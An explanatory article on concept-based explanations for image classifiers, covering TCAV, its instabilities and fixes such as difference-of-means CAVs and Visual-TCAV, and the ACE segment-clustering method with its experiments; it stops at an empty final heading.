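# Concept-based explanations: how human-meaningful concepts are found automatically in image and text classifiers

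## What a concept-based explanation is

A concept-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's prediction in terms of concepts that people can recognise and name, such as textures, shapes and parts of objects. For example, the presence of wheels may help explain why a model classifies an image as a vehicle (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026, *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*). Most of the research concerns classifiers, which are models that assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Most of these classify photographs, though some classify text. Older explanation methods identify the individual pixels or words that influenced a prediction. Concepts are larger and recur across inputs, so a single concept can help explain thousands of predictions. Concept discovery means finding candidate concepts with an algorithm instead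 of asking people to list them.

### Inside an image classifier

In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) set out to explain Inception-V3, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to sort pictures into 1,000 classes such as "police van". A photograph enters the network as a long list of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. The network has a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new list from the previous one. The numbers a layer produces for a photograph are the layer's activations for that photograph. A list of *m* numbers is also a point in a space with *m* dimensions, so every photograph has a position in each layer's activation space, and we can measure the distance between two photographs there.

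Early and late layers carry different information, so the choice of layer affects which concepts are found. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained simple classifiers to recognise concepts from the activations of one layer at a time. Colours were easy to recognise at every depth, while objects and people became easier towards the end of the network. Ghorbani and colleagues chose a late layer as a compromise, because earlier layers were better for comparing textures and later ones for comparing objects.

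The last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, which has no upper or lower limit. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The classifier predicts the class with the highest logit.

A gradient measures how steeply a logit rises or falls when one of the numbers feeding into it changes slightly. If $h_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$ for photograph $x$, the gradient for the pixel at position $(a,b)$ is

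$$\frac{\partial h_k(x)}{\partial x_{a,b}}.$$

A large value means a small change to this pixel would noticeably affect the score for "police van". The same calculation works for the activations of any intermediate layer, and several concept-based methods depend on this.

### Saliency maps and their critics

A saliency map colours each pixel of a photograph by how much it matters to the prediction. Many methods measure this with the gradient, but others need no access to the inside of the network. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) cover the photograph with thousands of random masks, record the probability of the class each time, and average the masks with those probabilities as weights. Regions that keep the probability high when visible end up bright. In one of their examples, a network had found a cow in a photograph of sheep. The map for "cow" lit up over the one black sheep, and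 Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that black sheep were scarce in the training data.

In the sheep photograph, the location was enough, but often it is not. If a map highlights the side of a police van, the model could be responding to the lettering, the badge, the paintwork or the shape of the door, and the map would look the same in each case. Critics say such maps show which part of an image influenced the model, but not which feature of that part did. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an animal's ears. A map can show that the ears matter without showing whether the relevant feature is a pointed tip or a broad base.

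Colin and colleagues also tested whether the maps help people. Their 1,150 participants studied pictures together with a classifier's predictions, some with saliency maps and some without, and then guessed its predictions for new pictures. On a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, the best of six mapping methods raised the accuracy of the guesses to about 1.34 times the level without maps. On two families of leaves that laypeople cannot tell apart, the best methods reached 1.13 times the level without maps. No method helped on kit foxes and red foxes, which the classifier often confused. Colin and colleagues suggest that the highlighted regions of the two foxes look too much alike for location to be informative. This explanation is plausible but not settled, because the evidence is a correlation across three tasks. They tested no concept-based method, so the study can't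 show that concepts would have done better.

Kim and colleagues ran a smaller but more direct experiment. They trained networks on photographs with a caption printed in the picture, and separately established whether each network relied on the image or the caption. Fifty people then looked at saliency maps and rated how important the image and the caption were. They picked the right one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

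### What counts as a concept

Ghorbani and colleagues concede that "a precise definition of a concept is not easy". They instead list three properties a concept should have, and describe the list as a starting point.

- Meaningfulness: an example of the concept means something on its own, and different people attach similar meanings to it. A single pixel fails here, while a patch of image that contains a wheel may pass.
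- Coherency: examples of the concept look like one another and unlike examples of other concepts.
- Importance: the concept has to be present for the model to predict the class correctly.

The first two properties concern people and the third concerns the model, so they need not occur together. For police vans, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the word "Police" on the bodywork was important to the network but the asphalt under the wheels was not, although asphalt is just as easy to recognise. The opposite case is a bigger problem, because an explanation limited to things people can name will leave out a pattern that nobody can name, even if the network depends on it.

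Later authors have not agreed on a definition either. According to the survey *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024), the most common definition is a notion that natural language can describe, such as "ear", "fluffy" or "fluffy ear", while other authors mean a meaningful region of an image. Kůr and colleagues define a concept mathematically as any function that takes an input and returns a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). This definition is precise, but it does not require a concept to mean anything to people, so a function that nobody could name also counts.

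To get coherent concepts without human sorting, researchers often use clustering, which groups points that lie close together. In the k-means algorithm, the user chooses a number of groups, *k*, and the algorithm places *k* centres in the activation space. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. If the points are the activations of small pieces cut from photographs of police vans, the wheels should end up in one group and the windows in another. This works only to the extent that similar-looking pieces have similar activations. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that things with similar activations may not seem similar to a person.

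### One prediction or a whole class

Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation accounts for one prediction. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) defines it as considering only how the model behaves on inputs close to the one being explained. A global explanation describes a general trend, for a class or for the whole model. Saliency maps are local. Kim and colleagues ask what a person should conclude if the ears are brighter in one cat picture's map than in another's. To learn how much ears matter for cats in general, the person would have to go through the maps one by one.

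A concept can have both global and local importance, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a model scores a photograph for concepts such as wheels and lettering, then multiplies each score by a fixed weight to get the logit for "police van". The weight for wheels is global because it describes the whole class. The local importance of wheels is their influence on the prediction for one photograph, and *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against judging it by the wheel score alone. If the weight is close to zero, wheels barely affect the prediction, even when the photograph scores very high for them.

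Concepts can be used to explain a finished model or built into a new one. Post hoc explanations leave the trained model unchanged, which suits anyone who already has a classifier that works well. However, the explanation is separate from the model and may describe it incorrectly. Making concepts part of the model's own calculation avoids this particular problem, but Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, note that such models often perform worse than unrestricted ones.

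### How researchers judge an explanation

Understandability is how reliably people recognise a concept, distinguish it from others and describe it in similar terms. Measuring it requires human participants. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) show people a photograph with one region highlighted and ask which of five sets of examples the region belongs to. The participants also mark which sets they recognise and describe each of those in one or two words, and the researchers compute how similar the descriptions are. These tests assess each concept separately, but an explanation made of clear concepts can still be hard to follow if it has too many or combines them in a complicated way. For this reason, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*, limit their explanations to 16 concepts in a simple weighted sum.

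Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model uses to reach its prediction. A common test is to try to reproduce the model's output from the explanation alone. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that reproducing the output can mean several things. The strictest version requires the same scores for every class on every possible image, a weaker one requires the same scores on a test collection, and the weakest requires only the same highest-scoring class, so an explanation can pass it even when its scores differ from the model's.

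Faithfulness trades off against understandability. Colin and colleagues give the extreme example of a printout of all the model's parameters, which would be perfectly faithful but useless. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured the trade-off on three classifiers of indoor and outdoor scenes. In all three, the explanation came closer to the model's output when concept scores could be any real number than when they had to be yes or no, which people find easier to reason with. For the classifier with the finest categories, the average distance was 2.20 with real-number scores and 4.12 with yes-or-no scores.

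Completeness is how fully a set of concepts accounts for the model's predictions. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, take the concept scores, reconstruct the activations from them as well as possible, and run the rest of the network on the result. Their completeness score is

$$\eta = \frac{A_{\text{concepts}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{model}} - A_{\text{random}}},$$

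where the three terms are the accuracy reached through the concepts, the accuracy of random guessing and the accuracy of the original model. If the model is right on 80% of photographs, the concepts recover 60% and guessing gives 0.1%, the score is about 0.75.

Yeh and colleagues use a small example to show why checking concepts one at a time is not enough. In it, a model answers "yes" when an odd number of its concepts are present, and each concept is present half the time. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can predict the answer no better than chance, so the score is 0. Adding the last concept raises it to 1. One weakness of the measure is that it compares accuracies, so a reconstruction that made as many mistakes as the model, but on different photographs, would still score 1.

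Other authors use "completeness" to mean something else. Kůr and colleagues separate model completeness, meaning that the concepts hold enough information to recover the output, from attribution completeness, meaning that the contributions credited to each concept, plus a fixed baseline, add up to the output. Readers need to know which of these was measured to interpret a claim that a method is "complete".

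Insertion and deletion tests check whether the pixels or concepts that an explanation ranks as important affect the prediction. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the current form of these tests for pixels. Their deletion test greys out the pixels of a goldfish photograph, for example, starting with the most important, and plots the probability of "goldfish". If the explanation is good, the curve drops sharply and the area under it is small. The insertion test starts with a heavily blurred photograph and restores pixels in the same order, so a good explanation produces a quick rise and a large area. Grobrügge and colleagues apply both tests to concepts by masking or revealing all the regions that belong to one concept at a time and recording the classifier's accuracy over many images.

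The tests are attractive because they need no human judges, but they feed the network strange images. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that revealing an oval region on a plain background may lead a classifier to predict "balloon", so they start from a blurred image instead. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that deletion tests are an unreliable measure of faithfulness, because greying out a region may not remove the concept completely or may damage other concepts too, and because a network can behave unpredictably on images unlike any it was trained on.

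### Where the concepts come from

Researchers disagree most about where the concepts should come from. In TCAV (Kim and colleagues), people choose a concept, collect example images of it and test how sensitive a class is to it. ACE (Ghorbani and colleagues) cuts photographs of one class into segments and clusters them, so nobody has to name concepts in advance. A third group of methods, including *CRAFT*, breaks the model's activations into recurring components, and people interpret each component from the image regions where it is strongest. Grobrügge and colleagues get their segments from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a pretrained network that outlines objects and parts in almost any photograph. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) uses a related model that finds the regions matching a written description. Concept bottleneck models make the concepts part of the classifier,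 which first scores each concept and then predicts the class from those scores alone. For text, *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a classifier that learns its own concepts during training, without human annotation.

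## Concepts chosen by people and tested with TCAV

People who use a classifier often already suspect a problem with it. For example, a dermatologist may worry that a skin-cancer model responds to the ruler in a photograph instead of the mole. People can test such a suspicion directly if they choose the concepts themselves. The best-known method for this is TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". Kim and colleagues designed it for people with little knowledge of machine learning, and it works on a trained network without changing it. The concept does not have to be one of the network's classes or a label in its training data. Kim and colleagues tested two widely used image networks for gender and race, neither of which was a class in the networks, and found that "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron".

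### How TCAV works

To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", a person collects images of striped things and a set of random images. The set of concept images can be small. Kim and colleagues took 30 images per concept from a search engine to study the class "dumbbell", and found that arms mattered more than the other concepts they tried.

The user then chooses a layer of the network and records its activations for both sets. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary, called a hyperplane. The concept activation vector (CAV) is at right angles to this boundary and points towards the side with the striped images. It usually has a length of 1, because only its direction matters.

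The next step is to find out what happens to the score for "zebra" when the activations of a zebra photograph move a tiny distance along this arrow. If $a_j$ is the photograph's $j$-th activation in the chosen layer, $h_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $v_j$ is the $j$-th number in the CAV, the photograph's sensitivity to the concept is

$$S = \sum_j \frac{\partial h_k}{\partial a_j}\, v_j.$$

This is a directional derivative, the dot product of the logit's gradient and the CAV. For example, in a layer with two activations, the CAV for "striped" might be (0.6, 0.8). For a photograph with gradient (2, −1), the sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a step towards "striped" raises the score for "zebra". For another photograph, with gradient (1, −1), the sensitivity is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the same step lowers the score.

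The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs with a positive sensitivity. If the class has $n$ photographs and $n_+$ of them have a positive sensitivity, the score is

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{n_+}{n}.$$

If eight of ten zebra photographs have positive values, the score is 0.8. A score near 1 means the concept almost always pushes the network towards the class. A score near 0 usually means it pushes the network away from the class, and a score near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

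The score does not depend on the size of each effect. It would still be 0.8 if the eight positive values were all 0.001 and the two negative ones were −5. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could account for size, but they preferred a number that is easy to interpret across a whole class.

Users can also build a relative CAV by replacing the random images with images of contrasting concepts. If a CAV for stripes is trained against dotted and meshed textures, it points towards what distinguishes stripes from other textures, not towards texture in general. Many published TCAV results use relative CAVs.

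### The significance test

A linear classifier will produce a CAV even from a random assortment of "concept" images. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random images each time. They then apply a two-sided t-test to the scores and discard the concept unless the average differs significantly from 0.5. In one layer of the network GoogLeNet, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed the test.

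Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, compare the concept's scores with those of CAVs trained on two sets of random images. This way, they don't have to assume that a meaningless direction would score exactly 0.5.

Both tests can only show that an effect is unlikely to be due to random sampling. With 500 runs, even an average of 0.52 could pass. They also can't establish that the CAV represents the concept the user had in mind.

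### The evidence in the original paper

A TCAV score is hard to check on an ordinary network because nobody knows what the network relies on. Kim and colleagues therefore built a case where they could find out. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and printed the class name at the bottom as a caption. In some versions of the dataset, they replaced a fixed share of the captions with random words, making the captions less useful. They trained four networks on different versions and tested them on photographs without captions. A network should do badly on these if it relied on the caption, but still do well if it relied on the image.

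For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the image, and the TCAV score for the image concept was high in each. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the image concept both rose with the share of wrong captions. The match between TCAV scores and the networks' behavior is encouraging, but it comes from a few small experiments where the researchers knew which two concepts to compare.

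The same networks supplied the saliency maps for the test described earlier, in which people did barely better than guessing. Each person did six tasks across three classes and two saliency methods, rating the image and the caption on ten-point scales. Whenever one saliency method led people to the right concept, the other did not. These results are good evidence against those maps but weaker evidence for TCAV, because the test did not measure how well people would have understood TCAV scores.

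Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from level 0 (none) to level 4 (most severe). At level 4, the signs doctors use to diagnose that level had high scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. At level 1, a type of aneurysm more typical of level 2 also had a fairly high score. This fitted a known error, in which the network often graded level 1 cases as level 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight at level 1. The TCAV scores therefore gave a plausible reason for the error in terms a doctor could use, but Kim and colleagues did not correct the network to see whether the error disappeared.

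### Scores that change between runs

Later researchers have found several ways in which a TCAV score can mislead. The simplest is that the score depends on which random images the user samples. According to *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025), a user may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and reach opposite conclusions about whether the concept matters.

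Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variance of the CAV shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random images, and their experiments on images, tables and text agree. But the variance of the TCAV score often stops falling as *N* grows. They attribute this largely to photographs whose sensitivity is close to zero. A tiny change in the CAV can turn a sensitivity of +0.001 into −0.001, and the photograph then switches from counting fully to not counting at all. For stable scores, they recommend dividing the random images over many runs and averaging the results.

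Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, question that advice because dividing the images leaves fewer for each CAV and makes each one noisier. They recommend training one CAV on all the images and replacing the yes-or-no count with a gradual one. Each photograph contributes $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets how steep it is. With $\alpha = 5$, the sensitivities 0.4 and −0.2 from the example above would count as 0.98 and 0.16, while a value of 0.01 would count as 0.52. A small error near zero then barely changes the total. If the sensitivities follow a normal distribution, one choice of $\alpha$ gives the same average score as many runs would, with no more variance. Averaging over runs is still advisable for anyone who keeps the original score.

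### Scores that change between layers

Users must also choose a layer, and Nicolson and colleagues show that this choice can reverse the result. They created Elements, a dataset of artificial images containing coloured and textured shapes, so that they would know which concepts define each class. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" appeared to have a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next. The classifiers behind the CAVs were more than 93% accurate in every layer, so checking their accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

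Nicolson and colleagues measured how often layers agree by calculating a consistency score for each pair of concept and class. The score is 1 if the concept falls on the same side of the random baseline in every layer and 0 if the layers split evenly. With four layers, a three-to-one split gives 0.5. The average was 0.841 on Elements and 0.868 on a network trained on ImageNet, so layers usually agree, but 23% of the scores on Elements and 14% on ImageNet were 0.5 or lower. They advise computing CAVs for several layers and treating disagreement as a reason not to draw a conclusion.

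He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, instead merge the CAVs from all layers into one shared vector and translate it back into each layer before computing the scores. For "dotted" and zebras in GoogLeNet, the standard deviation of the score across layers fell from 0.218 to 0.019. They trained the merging step to minimise this variation, so the drop is little evidence that the new scores are more accurate. If layers represent different aspects of a concept, as Nicolson and colleagues suspect, forcing their scores to match could hide a real difference.

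### Entangled concepts and dependence on position

A CAV can also represent more than its label suggests. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on a version of Elements in which only triangles could be red. They then tested the class "striped triangles", which does not depend on colour, and "red" still had a high TCAV score. The network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so it probably was not relying on red. More likely, the CAV for "red" pointed partly towards "triangle".

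Users can look for such entanglement by comparing the directions of the concepts' CAVs, usually with cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. If two CAVs are unexpectedly similar, a high score for one concept may be due to the other. Even a normal CAV may represent more than its concept. In Elements, the CAV for "red" pointed away from those for "blue" and "green", so it also represented the absence of those colours.

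Position can get mixed into a CAV in the same way. In many image networks, a layer's activations form a grid that roughly follows the layout of the photograph. If the striped things in the example images are mostly on the left, the CAV will represent "stripes on the left". To check for this, Nicolson and colleagues recommend measuring how strong the CAV is at each point of the grid. They also used position-dependent CAVs to show that a network treated stripes on the left and right differently. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes on the left had high scores, while those for stripes on the right often had no significant effect.

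Nicolson and colleagues then applied their own advice to a network that detects melanoma. The classifiers for medical concepts reached only 50–65% accuracy, not far above guessing, when the comparison set was random images. Accuracy rose to 60–75% with images in which doctors had marked the concept as absent, but opposite concepts such as regular and irregular blood vessels then had similar CAVs, perhaps because they shared comparison images. They concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores. A user who looked only at the scores would have missed this, because many were consistent across layers and seemed to agree with medical knowledge.

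### Directions that drift from the concept

The linear classifier is another source of error, because the direction that best separates two sets of images is not always the direction in which the concept changes the activations (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022, *Navigating Neural Space*).

A classifier can detect a concept very well and still produce a TCAV result with the wrong sign. Suppose that adding stripes to an image raises the first of two activations by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the concept's true direction is (1, 0). Suppose also that something unrelated, such as brightness, raises or lowers both activations by the same amount. The best way to detect stripes is then to subtract the second activation from the first, which cancels out the brightness, so a classifier will learn a direction close to (1, −1). If the gradient for a photograph is (0.5, 1), the true direction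 gives a sensitivity of 0.5, but the classifier's direction gives about −0.5.

The remedy is to drop the classifier and subtract the average activations of the random images from the average activations of the concept images:

$$v_C = \bar{a}_{\text{concept}} - \bar{a}_{\text{random}}.$$

In the example, brightness averages out and the result is (1, 0). *FastCAV* (2025) subtracts the average of all the images instead, which gives an arrow in the same direction. These difference-of-means CAVs have no settings to tune, and Wenkmann and Garreau cite them as about 46 times faster on average than logistic regression, a common linear classifier.

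Pahde and colleagues compared difference-of-means CAVs with CAVs from classifiers on artificial pictures of birds. Each of the ten classes had one defining part, such as the beak or the wings, and the other parts varied at random. The networks had to use the defining part, so its TCAV score should be far from 0.5. With difference-of-means CAVs, the score was as far from 0.5 as possible on all three networks. With CAVs from classifiers, this happened on only one.

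In another test, Pahde and colleagues retrained skin-lesion networks to stop using a timestamp they had planted in some of the training images. They penalised sensitivity along the timestamp's CAV and measured how much of the prediction still came from the timestamp. On one network, the share fell from 0.62 to 0.55 when the CAV came from a common linear classifier, and to 0.26 when it came from a difference of means. On another network, the two methods gave almost the same result (0.29 and 0.28). Pahde and colleagues still consider classifiers the better choice for detecting whether a concept is present, since classifiers are trained for that task.

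Averaging does not remove other features that the concept images share. If most photographs of horses show a field, the average difference will include the field. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how well a classifier can perform using such associations. They trained one to recognise horses from activations, collected horse-free images that it wrongly marked as horses, and used those images as the examples of "horse" to train a second classifier. They repeated this for 148 kinds of object. The second classifiers were trained without images of the object but recognised it with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the normal classifiers and 50% for guessing.

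The CAVs of the two classifiers were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. Some of this similarity arises because the first classifier selected the images for the second, but that selection explains the high accuracy less easily. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues show that high accuracy does not prove that a CAV represents its label, although many users treat it as proof. They suggest looking at which parts of an image a CAV responds to.

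### Adding location and size with Visual-TCAV

*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) shows where in an image a network detects a concept, and also measures the size of each concept's effect. It computes a difference-of-means CAV and averages it over all positions, so that the result does not depend on where the concept appeared in the example images. This gives one weight for each of the layer's feature maps, the grids that record where a particular pattern occurs. The weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero, forms a map of where the network detects the concept in a photograph. If the map for "striped" highlights the sky, the CAV does not represent stripes.

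De Santis and colleagues use integrated gradients to estimate how much the concept contributes. This technique raises the activations step by step from zero to their actual values and adds up the gradients along the way to give each activation a share of the change in the logit. They count only the positive shares, weighted by how strongly each feature map and position matches the concept. Unlike TCAV, this method can estimate how much a concept contributes to the logit for a single image. For a photograph of an ox that a network had classified as a Dalmatian, "spotted" accounted for more than half of the logit for "Dalmatian".

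One experiment compared TCAV with Visual-TCAV on networks trained to recognise cucumbers, taxis and zebras. The share of training images with a coloured letter tag ranged from 0% to 100% across the networks. Each network was then tested on images with the wrong tags to find out what it relied on, and the wrong tags caused more errors in networks trained with more tags. The Visual-TCAV values changed in line with this reliance, but TCAV gave high scores to both the objects and the tags in every network trained with tags. TCAV could therefore show that a network had learned to use a tag, but not whether the tag mattered more than the object.

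Visual-TCAV users can't add up the contributions of concepts such as "car" and "wheel", because these concepts overlap. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that the method also cannot show whether the tested concepts cover everything the model has learned.

### The concepts nobody thinks to test

None of these improvements helps with a concept that nobody thought of. In the tag experiment, for example, the network trained with tags on every image ignored the zebra tag and classified any image as a zebra if it lacked the other two. De Santis and colleagues could work this out because they had added the tags, but someone who received only the finished network would have had no reason to collect images of coloured letters.

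Bianchi, Campi and colleagues describe further practical problems with choosing concepts by hand in *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*. A large dataset can have hundreds of classes, and each needs several concepts with their own example images. Users may know less about the task than the model does, and so may be unable to name the right concepts. People also tend to test what they already believe, which risks confirmation bias. ACE, one of the first methods to address these problems, uses an algorithm to propose concepts but still ranks them by their TCAV scores.

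## Concepts found by clustering image segments: the ACE method

ACE (automatic concept-based explanations) replaces hand-picked concepts with pieces cut from photographs of a class. Ghorbani and colleagues designed it to keep users' biases out of the choice of concepts. *Automating interpretability* (Ghorbani, Wexler and Kim, 2019), an early version of the ACE paper, adds that there may be far too many plausible concepts to test one by one.

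ACE reduces this bias but does not remove it. People still choose the photographs, the layer and the number of clusters, and they still have to interpret each discovered concept. A draft of the paper went too far in claiming that ACE removes the need for people to inspect the model's behaviour. In a review published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019), one reviewer called this message harmful, because segmentation software can produce garbage and nobody can debug a model with bad concepts. Ghorbani and colleagues agreed in their published reply that the goal is to help human experts, not replace them.

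### From 50 photographs to a list of concepts

Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on Inception-V3 for 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. For each class, such as "basketball", ACE started with 50 training photographs. When a reviewer asked why 50 was enough, the researchers answered that TCAV works well with 10 to 20 examples of a concept, and that the relevant concepts may be common in photographs of the class. ACE will therefore probably miss a concept that appears in only one basketball photograph in a hundred.

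An algorithm called SLIC divides each photograph into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour. It works much like k-means, but groups pixels by colour and position. ACE runs SLIC three times on each photograph, with the target number of segments set to 15, 50 and 80, because concepts come in different sizes. A large segment might contain a player's upper body, and a small one might contain a hand. If two segments are nearly identical, ACE drops one of them. It measures their overlap by Jaccard similarity, which is the area they share divided by the area they cover together.

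The network accepts only images of a fixed size, but the segments are small and irregular, so ACE enlarges each one to that size and fills the space around it with grey. The grey has a value of 117 on a scale from 0 to 255, which becomes zero in the network's input. Enlarging the segments helps ACE match near and distant versions of the same thing. In one class, it grouped two car windows although one was twice as large as the other.

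ACE runs each enlarged segment through the network and records the activations in a late layer called mixed_8. It then sorts the activations into 25 clusters with k-means. Ghorbani and colleagues tried other clustering methods, but k-means gave the best results. One alternative, Affinity Propagation, usually produced 30 to 70 clusters, which they had to merge.

Some segments fit their cluster poorly, so ACE keeps only the 40 segments closest to each centre. It also rejects a whole cluster unless it meets one of three conditions:

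- The segments come from more than half of the photographs. The ball qualifies this way, because it appears in every photograph but usually only once.
- The segments come from more than a quarter of the photographs and the cluster is fairly large. Many basketball photographs have no visible hands, but hands are common in the rest.
- The cluster is very large, even if its segments come from few photographs. Few basketball photographs show a crowd, but a crowd fills so much of the picture that SLIC cuts it into many segments.

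The early version of the paper sets the two size limits at 40 and 80 segments, and the final version at 50 and 100. A trimmed cluster has at most 40 segments, so these limits only make sense if ACE applies them before trimming.

Finally, ACE computes a TCAV score for each remaining concept, using new photographs of the class, and ranks the concepts by score. The user sees example segments for each concept and has to name it. In the published code (*ACE*, 2019), Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues recommend comparing each concept with more than 20 sets of random images. Kim and colleagues typically used 500 runs for TCAV, so a user who uses close to 20 sets should expect noisier scores.

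### How much ACE discards

With these settings, the number of segments at the start is

$$50 \times (15 + 50 + 80) = 7{,}250,$$

and the number at the end is at most

$$25 \times 40 = 1{,}000.$$

ACE therefore discards at least 86% of the segments, and more if it rejects whole clusters. The remaining segments could still cover much of the photographs, because each pixel belongs to three segments, one for each resolution. The 750 segments from the coarsest resolution alone would cover all 50 photographs.

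ACE does not measure what the discarded segments contained. Grobrügge and colleagues criticize it for ignoring this loss of information, and *CRAFT* raises the same concern. If the network relies on a texture whose segments are scattered over several clusters, ACE may drop most of them as outliers, and the user could not tell from the final list that anything important was missing.

### Tests with people

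To test whether the concepts were coherent, Ghorbani and colleagues gave 30 people an intruder task. Each question showed six images, and participants had to find the one that did not belong. Fifteen questions used randomly chosen ACE concepts, and fifteen used concepts from a hand-labelled dataset. Participants answered 99% of the ACE questions correctly (14.9 out of 15) and 97% of the hand-labelled ones (14.6 out of 15). Guessing would have given about 17%.

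These results are good evidence that the segments in an ACE concept look alike to people. They don't show that ACE concepts are better than hand-labelled ones, because both scores are close to the maximum and differ by only a third of a question. ACE also has an advantage in this task, since it keeps only the segments closest to the centre of each cluster.

Images can look alike without meaning anything in particular, so in a second test participants chose the more meaningful of two sets of segments, one from a single ACE concept and one random. They chose the ACE set 95.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

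They also described the set in one word. On average, 56% of participants used the most common word for a set, and 77% used one of the two most common. Ghorbani and colleagues consider this strong evidence that each set captures one coherent concept. However, when a reviewer asked how similar the descriptions were, they calculated that two participants gave the same answer to an average of only 5.8 of the 15 questions (39%). Some of this disagreement is harmless, but "bike" and "wheel", for example, could describe the same set of segments and yet suggest different things about what the network has learned.

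### Tests on the network

Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether the concepts with high TCAV scores affect the network's predictions. They matched each segment of a test photograph to the nearest concept, then added segments to an empty image in order of their concepts' scores. In the early version of the paper, the five highest-scoring concepts were enough to reach 90% of the original accuracy, while the lowest-scoring concepts reached about 20%. When the top five concepts were removed from complete photographs, the network misclassified more than 60% of the photographs it had previously classified correctly. Adding or removing concepts in random order had an intermediate effect.

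The difference between high-scoring and low-scoring concepts is large, but some of it could be due to area. If the high-scoring concepts cover more of the photograph, revealing them would help the network even if the TCAV scores were uninformative. Holding the visible area constant would separate the two explanations.

Another experiment tested whether the network could recognize objects without their overall arrangement. Ghorbani and colleagues placed segments from a class's most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. They tried different numbers of concepts, with 100 images for each, and used the number that worked best for each class. On average, the network assigned 39.6% of these images to the correct class, compared with 1% for images made from the five lowest-scoring concepts. With 1,000 classes, the chance level is 0.1% (the paper mistakenly gives 0.001%), so even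 the low-scoring concepts did about ten times better than chance.

The average success rate varied widely between classes. It was above 70% for about half of them, including zebras, leopards and drilling platforms, which were above 80%, but close to zero for police vans, rickshaws and bullet trains. A concept can be important to a class without being sufficient for it. The lettering on police vans, for example, had a high TCAV score, but the network almost never predicted "police van" from loose segments of the important police-van concepts alone.

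Ghorbani and colleagues see the high success rates as a sign of potentially shallow reasoning. The concern is reasonable, since a network that classifies scattered pieces of zebra skin as a zebra does not need to detect the animal's shape, though it may still use the shape when it is present.

### Basketball jerseys and other unexpected concepts

In the best-known ACE result, players' jerseys were a more important concept than the ball for the class "basketball". Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 training photographs of the class and found a jersey in 48 of them. A network can therefore do well on photographs like these by recognising jerseys, and training on them does little to teach it the difference between a jersey and a basketball.

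The stitching experiment supports this finding, because the network also predicted "basketball" for images made of loose jersey segments. This evidence is useful because it comes from the network's predictions, not from gradients. It does not prove that jerseys affect the prediction more than balls do, because TCAV scores ignore the size of each effect. Researchers could check whether the association causes mistakes by testing the network on images of basketballs without players and of players in jerseys without a ball.

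ACE found other associations that a user might not have thought to test. The background reef was important for lionfish, and the lights of a carousel mattered more than its horses. For the European gallinule, a water bird, the grass in the background had a TCAV score of 0.73, while parts of the bird scored 0.46. Ghorbani and colleagues conclude that the network may not recognise this bird reliably, and that training photographs with more varied backgrounds might help.

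The bird's low score in the gallinule class could also be due to the segmentation, if SLIC cut the bird into pieces that were hard to recognise. Ghorbani and colleagues mention that this class could have benefited from a segment containing the whole bird. A user cannot tell from the TCAV scores alone whether the segmentation or the network is responsible, and would need to look at the segments and test the network on gallinules without grass.

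### Limits of the segments and clusters

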